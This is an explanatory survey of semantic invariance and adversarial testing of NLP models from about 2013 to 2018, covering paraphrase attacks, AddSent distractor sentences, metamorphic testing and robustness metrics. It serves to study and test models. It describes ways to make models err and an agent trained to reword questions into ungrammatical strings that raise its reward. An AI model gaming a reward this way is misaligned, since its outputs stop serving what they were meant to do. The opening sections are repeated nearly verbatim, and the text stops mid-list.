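# Semantic invariance testing in NLP before large language models

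## What it means to test whether a model responds to meaning

Semantic invariance testing checks whether a language-processing program responds to what a text means or to how it is worded. The tester rewrites an input without changing its meaning, then compares the program's outputs for the two versions. If the outputs differ, at least one of them is normally wrong. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) took up such tests in earnest from about 2017. The leading programs then were neural networks that each did one narrow job, such as deciding whether a film review was favorable.

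*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a question-answering model that changes its answer when "What has" is contracted to "What's". The model receives a passage reporting that several high-profile cases in the United States have led people to look harder at misconduct by teachers. Asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", it correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". Asked "What's been the result of this publicity?", it answers "teacher misconduct", which wrongly implies that the publicity caused the misconduct.

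The definition behind the example is short. Write f for the model, x for an input and f(x) for the output. Let SemEq(x, x′) equal 1 if x and x′ have the same meaning and 0 if they do not. A failure is then a pair of inputs with

SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

A model has semantic invariance if no such pair exists. The 2018 paper calls the x′ of a failing pair a "semantically equivalent adversary". This is a kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer.

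Rewording a text without changing its meaning usually leaves the correct answer the same, but not always. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A change in meaning can also leave the label the same, as when a complaint about a flight to Denver is changed to one about a flight to San Jose and remains just as negative. In testing, a paraphrase is therefore a rewording that keeps the meaning, or at least everything that affects the correct answer.

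### Why text needs a judge

The practice of attacking models with tiny edits came from image recognition. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them by amounts too small to see. The altered picture looks the same, so nobody has to check whether it still shows the same object.

In text, by contrast, a reader can see even the smallest possible edit, which replaces one character. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Adding the three letters of "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while "How old are you?" and "What's your age?" share no words but ask the same thing. In the example above, the misspelling "What haL been the result of this publicity?" also changes the model's answer to "teacher misconduct", but it turns the question into nonsense, so it is hard to say what the model should have done.

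Jia and Liang (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that paraphrasing a sentence would be the direct counterpart of adding noise to an image, but that most edits change a sentence's meaning and no program could produce paraphrases reliably enough. They therefore built a different kind of test.

Back-translation made it possible to produce paraphrases in bulk. One machine translation system translates an English sentence into another language, and a second translates the result back into English. A good translation keeps the meaning but doesn't necessarily restore the original words, so the result is often a usable paraphrase. Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French as the intermediate languages. Their paraphrases tended to keep the original sentence structure, and the method missed rewordings that people found easily, such as "What is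 the blue van's location?" for "Where is the blue van?"

Some generated rewrites are wrong, so careful studies report a validity rate, the share of rewrites that human judges accept as keeping the meaning or the correct label. Without it, readers cannot tell how many of the model's changed answers were reasonable responses to a changed question.

### A test without an answer key

A tester can identify a failure without knowing the correct answer. If a question has exactly one right answer and the model gives different answers to two phrasings of it, at least one is wrong. The tester therefore doesn't need to label data by hand, which is slow, and can run rewrites on any text.

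Software engineers had the same idea two decades earlier. They call a way of checking whether an output is correct a "test oracle", and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can confirm by hand that the path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, so the tester can swap the two ends, run the program again and compare the distances. In the paper's worked example, a program with one faulty line reports a distance of 34. Further runs, one with the ends swapped and others over parts of the path, reveal the fault without the tester knowing the true distance beforehand.

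A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. The 2022 paper *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* takes the definition from software testing and applies it to language models, where the relation is a set R of permitted combinations of several inputs with their outputs. Semantic invariance is the special case with two inputs, in which R excludes every combination where the inputs mean the same and the outputs differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) names software metamorphic tests as the inspiration for its invariance tests and notes that these invariance tests run on unlabeled data.

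One relation can yield any number of tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) implemented 36 relations in software and ran about 560,000 tests on three large language models, the general-purpose successors of the networks described here. People still had to judge the results, and Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that the team examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found about 62% of them genuine. An apparent failure can be false because the rewrite accidentally changed the meaning, or because the two outputs differ but are both acceptable. The 2018 paper may include a false failure of the second kind, in which the answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", another name for the same fish.

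A pass proves less than a failure does. A shortest-path program could return the same distance in both directions and be wrong both times.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A language model can also pass an invariance test trivially, by not reacting to its input. Jia and Liang distinguished oversensitivity, where a model changes its output although only the wording has changed, from overstability, where it keeps its output although the meaning has changed. To illustrate overstability, they compared a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 with one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words but report different events, so a model that matches words will mistake one for the other. Instead of paraphrasing, Jia and Liang tested for this weakness by adding to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

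*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines the two errors in the same form. Both definitions start from an input x that the model labels correctly, and O(x) denotes the correct label of x.

- Oversensitivity: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Overstability: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x).

Invariance tests detect only oversensitivity. A program that labels every review "positive" passes every possible invariance test because its output never changes, but it is right half the time on a collection with equal numbers of good and bad reviews.

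Some real models give the same output even when the meaning of their input changes. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested DynoNet, a dialogue model for a game in which two programs chat to find the one entry their private lists share. DynoNet was unaffected by rewrites that had worked against two other dialogue models, and by much cruder edits that should have disrupted the conversation. Niu and Bansal concluded that it ignored everything in the language it received except the names of entities. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020), which calls overstability "undersensitivity", describes a question-answering model that was asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack. It answered "San Mateo" with probability 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced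 "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model gave the same answer with probability 0.99.

In a more recent medical study, *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reworded questions about chest X-rays. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer 9.4% of the time, and the smaller, related MedGemma-4B did so 18.2% of the time. Judged on invariance alone, the larger model is much better. But when a blank gray picture replaced the X-ray, the larger model kept its answer on 85.0% of questions, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one, so part of its steadiness probably came from answering without using the image. The paper omits another model's results on a whole dataset because that model was so biased toward answering "yes".

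Training a model to ignore changes that preserve meaning can also make it more likely to ignore changes that alter meaning. Chen and colleagues trained a model to withstand synonym swaps, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that swapped a word for its opposite, which work when the model's prediction stays the same, rose from 56% to 63%. I would not count a low flip rate in a model's favor unless the model also changes its prediction when it should.

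## What it means to test whether a model responds to meaning

Semantic invariance testing checks whether a computer program that processes language responds to a text's meaning or to its wording. The tester rewords an input without changing its meaning, then compares the program's outputs for the two versions. If the outputs differ, at least one is normally wrong. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, took up such tests in earnest from about 2017. The leading programs at that time were neural networks that each did one narrow job, such as deciding whether a film review was favorable.

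Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, give an example in which a question-answering model receives a passage about how several high-profile cases in the United States have led people to look harder at misconduct by teachers. Asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When the only change to the question is that "What has" is contracted to "What's", the model answers "teacher misconduct", which wrongly implies that the publicity caused the misconduct.

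The definition behind the example is short. Write f for the model, x for an input and f(x) for the output. Let SemEq(x, x′) equal 1 if x and x′ have the same meaning and 0 if they do not. A failure is then a pair of inputs with

SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

A model has semantic invariance if no such pair exists. The 2018 paper calls the x′ in a failing pair a "semantically equivalent adversary". This is one kind of adversarial example, an input altered so that a model errs even though the correct answer stays the same.

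Two texts with the same meaning usually have the same correct answer, but not always. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. A change in meaning can also leave the correct answer the same. For example, a complaint about a flight to Denver is just as negative if the flight goes to San Jose. In testing, a paraphrase is therefore a rewording that keeps the meaning, or at least everything that affects the correct answer.

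### Why text needs a judge

The practice of attacking models with tiny edits came from image recognition. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can alter all of them by amounts too small for people to see. The altered picture looks the same, so nobody has to check whether it still shows the same object.

In text, even the smallest possible edit, replacing one character, is visible to a reader. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Adding "not" reverses a sentence with three letters, while "How old are you?" and "What's your age?" share no words but mean the same thing. In the example above, the misspelling "What haL been the result of this publicity?" also changes the model's answer to "teacher misconduct", but it turns the question into nonsense, so it is hard to say what the model should have done.

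Jia and Liang (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that paraphrase would be the direct counterpart of image noise, but that paraphrases were hard to generate reliably because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They therefore built a different kind of test.

Back-translation made it possible to produce paraphrases in bulk. One machine translation system translates an English sentence into another language, and a second translates it back. A good translation keeps the meaning but not necessarily the original words, so the result is often a usable paraphrase. Ribeiro and colleagues translated through Portuguese and French. Their paraphrases tended to keep the original sentence structure, and the method missed some rewordings that people found, such as "What is the blue van's location?" for "Where is the blue van?"

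Some rewrites are wrong, so careful studies ask human judges for a validity rate, the share of rewrites that the judges accept as keeping the meaning or the correct label. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell how many of the model's changed answers were reasonable responses to a changed question.

### A test without an answer key

A tester can detect a failure without knowing the correct answer. If a question has exactly one right answer and the model gives different answers to the question and its rewrite, at least one of them is wrong. Testers can therefore use unlabeled text and avoid the slow work of labeling data by hand.

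Software engineers had the same idea two decades earlier. They call a way to check whether a program's output is right a "test oracle", and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, discuss a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must equal that from c to a, so the tester can swap the two ends, run the program again and compare the results. In their example, a program with a faulty line returns a distance of 34. Further runs, one with the ends swapped and others over parts of the path, expose the fault without the tester needing to know the true distance.

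A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) applies the general definition to language, defining a relation R as a set of permitted combinations of several inputs and their outputs. Semantic invariance is the special case with two inputs, where R excludes every combination in which the inputs have the same meaning but the outputs differ. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) say in *Beyond Accuracy* that software metamorphic tests inspired their invariance tests.

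One relation can generate any number of tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three large language models, the general-purpose successors of the networks described here. The team still had to check failures by hand. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports that they examined 937 apparent failures and found about 62% of them genuine. An apparent failure can be false because the rewrite accidentally changed the meaning, or because the two outputs differ but are both acceptable. The 2018 paper may include an example of the second kind. One of its sample failures is a change of answer from "chum salmon" to "keta", which is another name for the same fish.

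A pass proves less than a failure does. A shortest-path program could return the same distance in both directions and be wrong both times.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A language model can also pass an invariance test by not reacting to its input. Jia and Liang distinguish oversensitivity, which is changing the output when the wording changes but the meaning does not, from overstability, which is keeping the output when the meaning has changed. They illustrate overstability with two sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words but report different events, so a model that relies on matching words will confuse them. Instead of paraphrasing, Jia and Liang's test exploits this weakness by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles the question but does not answer it.

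Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define the two errors in the same form. They write O(x) for the correct label of x and start from an input that the model labels correctly.

- Oversensitivity: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Overstability: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x).

Invariance tests detect only oversensitivity. A program that outputs "positive" for every review passes all of them, because f(x) equals f(x′) for any pair of inputs, but it is right only half the time on a collection with equal numbers of good and bad reviews.

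Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested DynoNet, a dialogue model for a game in which two programs hold private lists and chat until they find the one entry on both lists. Rewrites that had affected other dialogue models had no effect on DynoNet. Edits that should have changed its behavior also had little effect, and Niu and Bansal concluded that DynoNet used only the names of entities in the language it received.

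A question-answering model can also keep its answer when the meaning of the question changes. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that was asked for the new name of Fort Caroline after a Spanish attack and correctly answered "San Mateo", with probability 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model gave the same answer, and its probability rose to 0.99.

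More recently, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested medical models on questions about chest X-rays, both by rewording the questions and by replacing the X-ray with a blank gray picture. When questions about whether a finding was present were reworded, MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 9.4% of them and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. The larger model was much more consistent under rewording, but it also kept its answer more often when the X-ray was replaced, on 85.0% of questions against 66.4%. Part of its consistency probably came from answers that never depended on the image.

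Reducing one error can also increase the other. Chen and colleagues trained an entailment model to resist synonym substitutions, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. During the same training, the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace a word with its opposite and succeed if the output doesn't change, rose from 56% to 63%. A low rate of changed answers is a good result only if the model also changes its answers when it should.

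### The tasks and the models

Most of the experiments from 2017 to 2021 used one of five tasks.

- In sentiment classification the model receives a text, often a film review or a tweet, and labels it positive or negative.
- In natural language inference, or entailment, it receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open.
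- In paraphrase identification it receives two sentences and decides whether they mean the same. A common collection consists of question pairs from the website Quora, with labels for duplicates.
- In extractive question answering it receives a passage and a question and picks out the stretch of the passage that answers it. The teacher example comes from the best-known collection, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles.
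- In visual question answering it receives an image and a question about it.

How f(x) and f(x′) can differ depends on the form of the output. A sentiment model with two labels can only switch from one label to the other. An extractive model can change its answer by dropping three words, and SQuAD's usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct", the answer "teacher misconduct" has two of the five correct words and no incorrect ones, so it scores about 0.57, but it fails the invariance test outright.

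Until 2018, the models being tested learned their task mostly from labeled examples. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers similar to the lists for words found in similar contexts. The sentiment model in the 2018 study, fastText, pools the vectors of single words and adjacent word pairs and classifies the result, so it captures very little of the sentence's structure. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks process a text word by word, updating a summary as they go. BiDAF, the model that failed on "What's been", combines LSTMs with a mechanism that links words in the question to words in the passage.

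BERT, which Google released in late 2018, introduced a different training procedure. The model is first pretrained on large amounts of unlabeled text and then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on labeled examples of one task. RoBERTa, from 2019, is a closely related model that was pretrained for longer.

### Flip rate, accuracy drop and worst case

The flip rate is the share of predictions that change after a rewrite. Studies differ in which items they include. In the 2018 user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues included only items the model had first answered correctly, so every flip was a new mistake. Other studies include all items, so they don't need labels.

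Many papers instead report an accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original wording minus accuracy on the rewrites. This can hide most of the changes in which questions the model gets right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right as first worded and 78 right after rewording. It may have gone from right to wrong on 2 questions and from wrong to right on none. At the other extreme, it may have gone from right to wrong on 22 and from wrong to right on all 20 that it first missed.

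| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong (a) | 2 | 22 |
| Wrong to right (b) | 0 | 20 |
| Total between right and wrong | 2 | 42 |
| Flip rate among the 80 first answered correctly | 2.5% | 27.5% |

Accuracy drops two points in both columns. If the model's answer to a question changes from one wrong answer to another, neither accuracy figure reflects the change.

Rewording can raise or lower accuracy. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, with reworded answer options. When they replaced only the correct answers, each with the paraphrase that the model scored highest, accuracy rose by about 8%. When they reworded only the wrong answers, it fell by about 12%. If a tester rewords all the options at once, a single accuracy figure shows only the net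 effect.

When each item has several rewrites, a tester can also count the item as failed if any rewrite produces an error. This measure suits a system that strangers will try to break, but it also picks up ordinary carelessness. Jia and Liang took the worst result over up to five versions of each passage with an added sentence, and the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on the same test, but only to 89.2 when one added sentence was picked at random. Much of the human loss came from mistakes unrelated to the added sentences. Someone with an independent 5% chance of error on each version has about a 23% chance of making at least one error in five versions.

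Any worst-case figure should therefore come with the number of rewrites. That number affects strict accuracy, which *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines as the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. For visual questions, this effect is one reason to prefer a graded measure such as the 2019 consensus score. The number of rewrites also affects flip rates when one changed answer among several paraphrases counts as a flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan use that rule, with an average of 3.5 paraphrases per question. On 500 questions, they compared it with the share of all pairs of wordings that produced different answers, and both measures ranked the models in the same order.

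## From 2013 to 2017: paraphrase as a gap in coverage, then as a test

Before 2017, question-answering researchers treated paraphrase mainly as a coverage problem. People ask for the same fact in many ways, and a system that recognizes only a few of them leaves the other questions unanswered. Researchers therefore used paraphrases to help their systems answer more questions, but seldom measured how often a system's answer changed when the wording did.

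### Many wordings, one query

*Paraphrase-Driven Learning for Open Question Answering* (Fader, Zettlemoyer and Etzioni, 2013) presents Paralex, a system that looks up answers in a database of 15 million facts extracted from web pages. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in authored(milne, winnie-the-pooh). "Who wrote the Winnie the Pooh books?" and "Who is poohs creator?" should both become the query authored(?, winnie-the-pooh).

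Paralex learned such equivalences from WikiAnswers, a website whose users could mark two questions as rewordings of each other. Fader and colleagues collected 18 million of these pairs. One cluster of questions includes "What relieves a hangover?", "Best remedy for a hangover?" and "How do you lose a hangover?"

Paralex starts with 16 hand-written patterns, such as "what is the r of e", where r is a relation and e an entity. This pattern turns "What is the population of New York?" into the query population(?, new-york). If WikiAnswers users have paired this question with "How big is NYC?", Paralex aligns the words of the two questions and infers that "how r is e" is another pattern, that "big" can mean population and that "nyc" means New York. It can then reuse each piece in other questions. Some inferences are wrong, such as treating "new mexico" as Mexico, so Paralex also learns to rank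 the possible queries.

The test set had 698 questions in 37 clusters, all chosen because the database could answer them. Paralex answered 42% of them correctly, compared with 10% for the hand-written patterns alone. However, a smaller share of the answers it gave were correct, 77% compared with 84%. On an unrestricted sample of WikiAnswers questions, Paralex answered about 6% correctly. Many of those questions were too complex for a single query or asked about facts that the database lacked.

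These clusters could have served as an invariance test, since all the questions in a cluster should have the same answers. Fader and colleagues relied on this principle to copy each human judgment of an answer to the other wordings, which turned about 2,000 judgments into 48,000. But they scored correct answers over the whole set and did not report how often Paralex answered two wordings differently.

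The raw clusters were also too unreliable for testing. In a random sample of 100 pairs, only 55 were real paraphrases. For example, users had paired "How big is the biggest mall?" with "Most expensive mall in the world?" Fader and colleagues removed such errors from their test clusters by hand.

Their next system made rewording a separate step. In *Open Question Answering Over Curated and Extracted Knowledge Bases* (Fader, Zettlemoyer and Etzioni, 2014), the system rewords "How can you tell if you have the flu?" as "What are signs of the flu?", which one of ten hand-written templates can turn into a query. The system had five million rewording rules from WikiAnswers. One of them changes "Why do we use computers?" to "What did computers replace?", which is a different question. Such a rule may still lead to a useful answer, and the system uses a learned score to decide how far to trust it.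 Removing the rewording rules lowered performance on two of three question sets, but not on the third, where the templates already covered many of the questions.

### Rewording a question to get a better answer

With several paraphrases of a question, a system can also combine the answers they produce. Dong, Mallinson and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Paraphrase for Question Answering*, generated paraphrases in three ways: by substituting words and phrases from a paraphrase database, by back-translation through German and by applying rules from WikiAnswers. Write q for the original question, q′ for any of its wordings, including q itself, and a for a candidate answer. The system computes

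p(a | q) = Σ p(a | q′) · p(q′ | q),

with the sum running over all the wordings. The first factor is the probability that the answering model gives to a when it receives q′. The second is the weight of that wording, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 under the original wording and 0.9 under a paraphrase. If the two wordings have equal weight, the combined probability is 0.6, and the right answer wins.

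A neural network sets the weights. Dong and colleagues trained it together with the answering model on questions and their correct answers, so it learned to give more weight to wordings that led to correct answers, whether or not they were good paraphrases. In one example, the original question is "what team do shaq play 4", in the simplified form the system uses. The answering model has trouble with the informal "4". The network gave slightly more weight to "what team do shaq play for" (0.278) than to the original (0.269), and much less to "which team have you play shaq" (0.065).

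The largest gain was on GraphQuestions, where average F1 rose from 15.9 to 20.4. *On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2016) had introduced that collection, which was designed with paraphrasing as an explicit characteristic of its questions. On WebQuestions, a collection based on Google search suggestions, F1 rose from 48.5 to 50.7. Giving every paraphrase equal weight raised the scores only to 16.1 and 48.8.

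Such gains show that the answering model was sensitive to wording, but they don't measure how often its answers changed. The method also doesn't guarantee semantic invariance, because two people who phrase the same question differently may get different sets of paraphrases and therefore different answers.

Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, went further and trained a program, which they call an agent, to reword questions by trial and error. The agent sent rewordings to BiDAF without access to its inner workings and received a reward based on the F1 of the answer. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and BiDAF looked for the answers in search-engine snippets. The agent produced 20 rewordings of each clue, and another network chose among the resulting answers.

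F1 on the test set rose from 34.6 to 45.6. Most of that gain came from making many attempts and choosing well among them. With the same kind of selection, the rewording program reached 42.9 before any trial-and-error training.

The training also made the rewordings less like English. The dataset reduces a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* to "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The trained agent's top rewording was "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Of its top rewordings, 99.8% began with "What is name". The reward did not favor fluent English or the original meaning, and repeating an informative word made it easier for BiDAF to match the question to a snippet. Buck and colleagues speculated that such systems mostly match patterns and rank text by relevance. They cited Jia and Liang, who had tested the same weakness directly.

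### A sentence that resembles the question

Jia and Liang looked for an input on which BiDAF did badly, unlike Buck and colleagues, who looked for the one on which it did best. Their main method, AddSent, builds a sentence in four steps and adds it to the end of a SQuAD passage, leaving the question unchanged.

1. Change the question's meaning. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
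2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, from a list covering 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the true answer.

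AddSent then runs the model with each approved sentence and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In another example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and BiDAF correctly answers "John Elway". When the passage also includes a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answers "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions. They had used only four of the models while developing the method, so the other twelve were a check on whether it worked more widely. No model scored above 47 F1, and the average of 36.4 was less than half the original average. When they picked one approved sentence at random, instead of the worst one for each model, the average was still only 46.6.

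Jia and Liang read 100 of the failures of one BiDAF version and found only one in which the added sentence could be taken as answering the question. Across the four main models, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. People who answered correctly at first and then incorrectly took their wrong answer from that sentence only 27.3% of the time.

The models could do even worse when the added text was gibberish. A variant called AddAny searches common words and words from the question for ten that lower the model's score, regardless of grammar. It reduced the average F1 of the four main models to 6.7.

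Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability because the model treats the question and the added sentence as a match although they differ in meaning. The effect looks like oversensitivity, since the model's output changes while the correct answer stays the same. Models did better when a run of words from the question also appeared in the original passage. For one BiDAF version, the passage contained a four-word run from the question in 41.5% of the questions the model continued to answer correctly and 21.0% of those it got wrong.

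AddSent leaves the question's wording unchanged, so its score does not estimate how often rewording would change a model's answer. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) also separates the two kinds of test, placing AddSent among those that alter meaning and the work of Ribeiro and colleagues among those that preserve it. Its authors knew of no dataset that combined the two.

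Training on similar examples raised BiDAF's score, but most of the gain disappeared when the test changed. Jia and Liang added sentences from the first three steps to BiDAF's training passages, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the list of false answers and moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original model. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. The later AddSent-Diverse used more varied examples to discourage such shortcuts.

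### People as test writers

Another way around the lack of automatic paraphrases was to ask people to write the tests. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest called Build It Break It, The Language Edition, in which "builders" supplied systems and "breakers" tried to find their limits. The main task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

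Breakers chose sentences from a set of 500 and made a small, targeted change to each. The original and the altered sentence formed a "minimal pair". A pair broke a system if the system classified only one of the two sentences correctly. The breakers could keep the sentiment, as in changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", or reverse it.

The contest compared six sentiment systems, three from builders and three that the organizers added. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each system, and these figures combine oversensitivity with overstability. In an example of oversensitivity, one pair changed "unexpected delight" to "thrill", which is just as favorable, and a simple system based on short word sequences switched its label from positive to negative. In an example of overstability, another pair changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turned a criticism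 into praise, but all six systems kept the label "negative".

A system could have a low breaking rate and still classify poorly, because a system that misclassified both sentences did not count as broken. The system with the lowest average F1 (0.457) had a breaking rate of 26%, close to the 25% of the system with the highest (0.528).

Human writers were better than programs at finding weaknesses. The two teams that relied on linguistic strategies, from Utrecht and Ohio State, earned breaking scores of 31.2 and 28.7. For each system, the score multiplies the share of a team's pairs that broke it by the system's ordinary accuracy, and the results are averaged over the systems. A Melbourne team that generated its pairs automatically, with some human checking, scored 19.3. The fourth team, from the company VTeX, used a network to generate new sentences and scored 7.5. Half of the network's output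 contained placeholders for unknown words, many of the other sentences were unchanged, and the team picked 100 usable ones by hand.

Breakers supplied the correct labels for their own pairs, and the organizers later found some of them questionable. Some breakers also changed so much of a sentence that it was hard to tell which change had caused the error. Ettinger and colleagues recommended that outsiders check both the labels and the pairs in future contests.

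### Paraphrases good enough for testing

The systems built for coverage could tolerate bad paraphrases. Dong and colleagues' network could give a poor wording little weight, and Buck and colleagues' selector could discard the answer it produced. A test has no such protection, so if 45% of its pairs ask different questions, as in the WikiAnswers sample, even a perfect model would seem to fail on many of them.

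Machine translation alone did not yet solve this. Buck and colleagues first trained their rewording program on translations between six languages, then had it translate English into English. Given "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?", it produced "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After further training on filtered WikiAnswers pairs, it produced "What year did superbowl take place?" This is readable but leaves out the month and day, so a model would be right to change its answer.

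Jia and Liang suggested that paraphrase generators could one day test models on many language tasks. In 2018 researchers began to do this with back-translation and with controlled paraphrase networks, which reword a sentence to fit a chosen structure, but they still needed human judges. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) trained a paraphrase generator on filtered WikiAnswers pairs and on pairs from Quora. Judges accepted 78.1% of its rewordings of SQuAD questions as equivalent to the originals.

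## 2018: Paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

Back-translation tends to replace words and leave sentence structure unchanged, so it rarely tests whether a model handles unfamiliar word order. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) to fill this gap. SCPN takes a sentence and a description of a grammatical structure, and generates a paraphrase meant to express the sentence's meaning in that structure.

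Earlier programs had done this with hand-written rules, which covered only a few structures. SCPN learned from examples instead, so it needed a very large number of paraphrase pairs in which the structure changes.

### Fifty million pairs

The pairs came from ParaNMT-50M, a dataset that Wieting and Gimpel (2017) made from CzEng, a collection of more than 51 million English sentences with Czech counterparts. They machine-translated the Czech sentences into English and paired each translation with the original English sentence. The work took over 10,000 GPU hours.

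Wieting and Gimpel chose CzEng from four collections partly because its sentences are short, which makes them easier to translate well, and partly because their structures vary most. Much of CzEng is film subtitles. In one pair, the original is "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss with your priest?" and the translation from Czech is "isn't that more a topic for your priest?" The translation has quite a different structure, but it also omits the question of whether the listener is sure.

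To find out how common such drift was, two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five bands of an automatic similarity score. In the top band, 86 of the 100 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, compared with 2 in the bottom band. Wieting and Gimpel estimated that the dataset holds about 30 million strong paraphrases, although weighting their ratings by the size of each band gives a figure closer to 26 million.

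### From a template to a sentence

Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on both sentences of every pair. A parser produces a tree. The top node, S, stands for the whole sentence and splits into phrases, such as a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP). These split further until every word has its own label. Written on one line without its words, the tree for "She drove home." is

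(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

where PRP marks a pronoun, VBD a past-tense verb and NN a noun.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sentences of a pair and p₂ the parse tree of s₂. During training, the network receives s₁ and p₂ and learns to produce s₂. The parser supplies p₂, so nobody has to label the change of structure by hand. The team also trained on each pair in the opposite direction.

Full trees are awkward for users to provide, so Iyyer and colleagues defined a template as the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home.", the template is S → NP VP followed by a period. But the network relied on the full tree to determine the output's length and clause order. When it received only templates, it often lost the meaning and produced short, formulaic sentences. The team solved this by training a second network to expand templates into full trees. The finished system works in five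 steps.

1. The parser produces a tree for the input sentence.
2. The user, or a program, picks a template. Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M.
3. The first network, the parse generator, reads the input's tree and the template and writes a full target tree.
4. The second network writes the paraphrase from the input sentence and the target tree.
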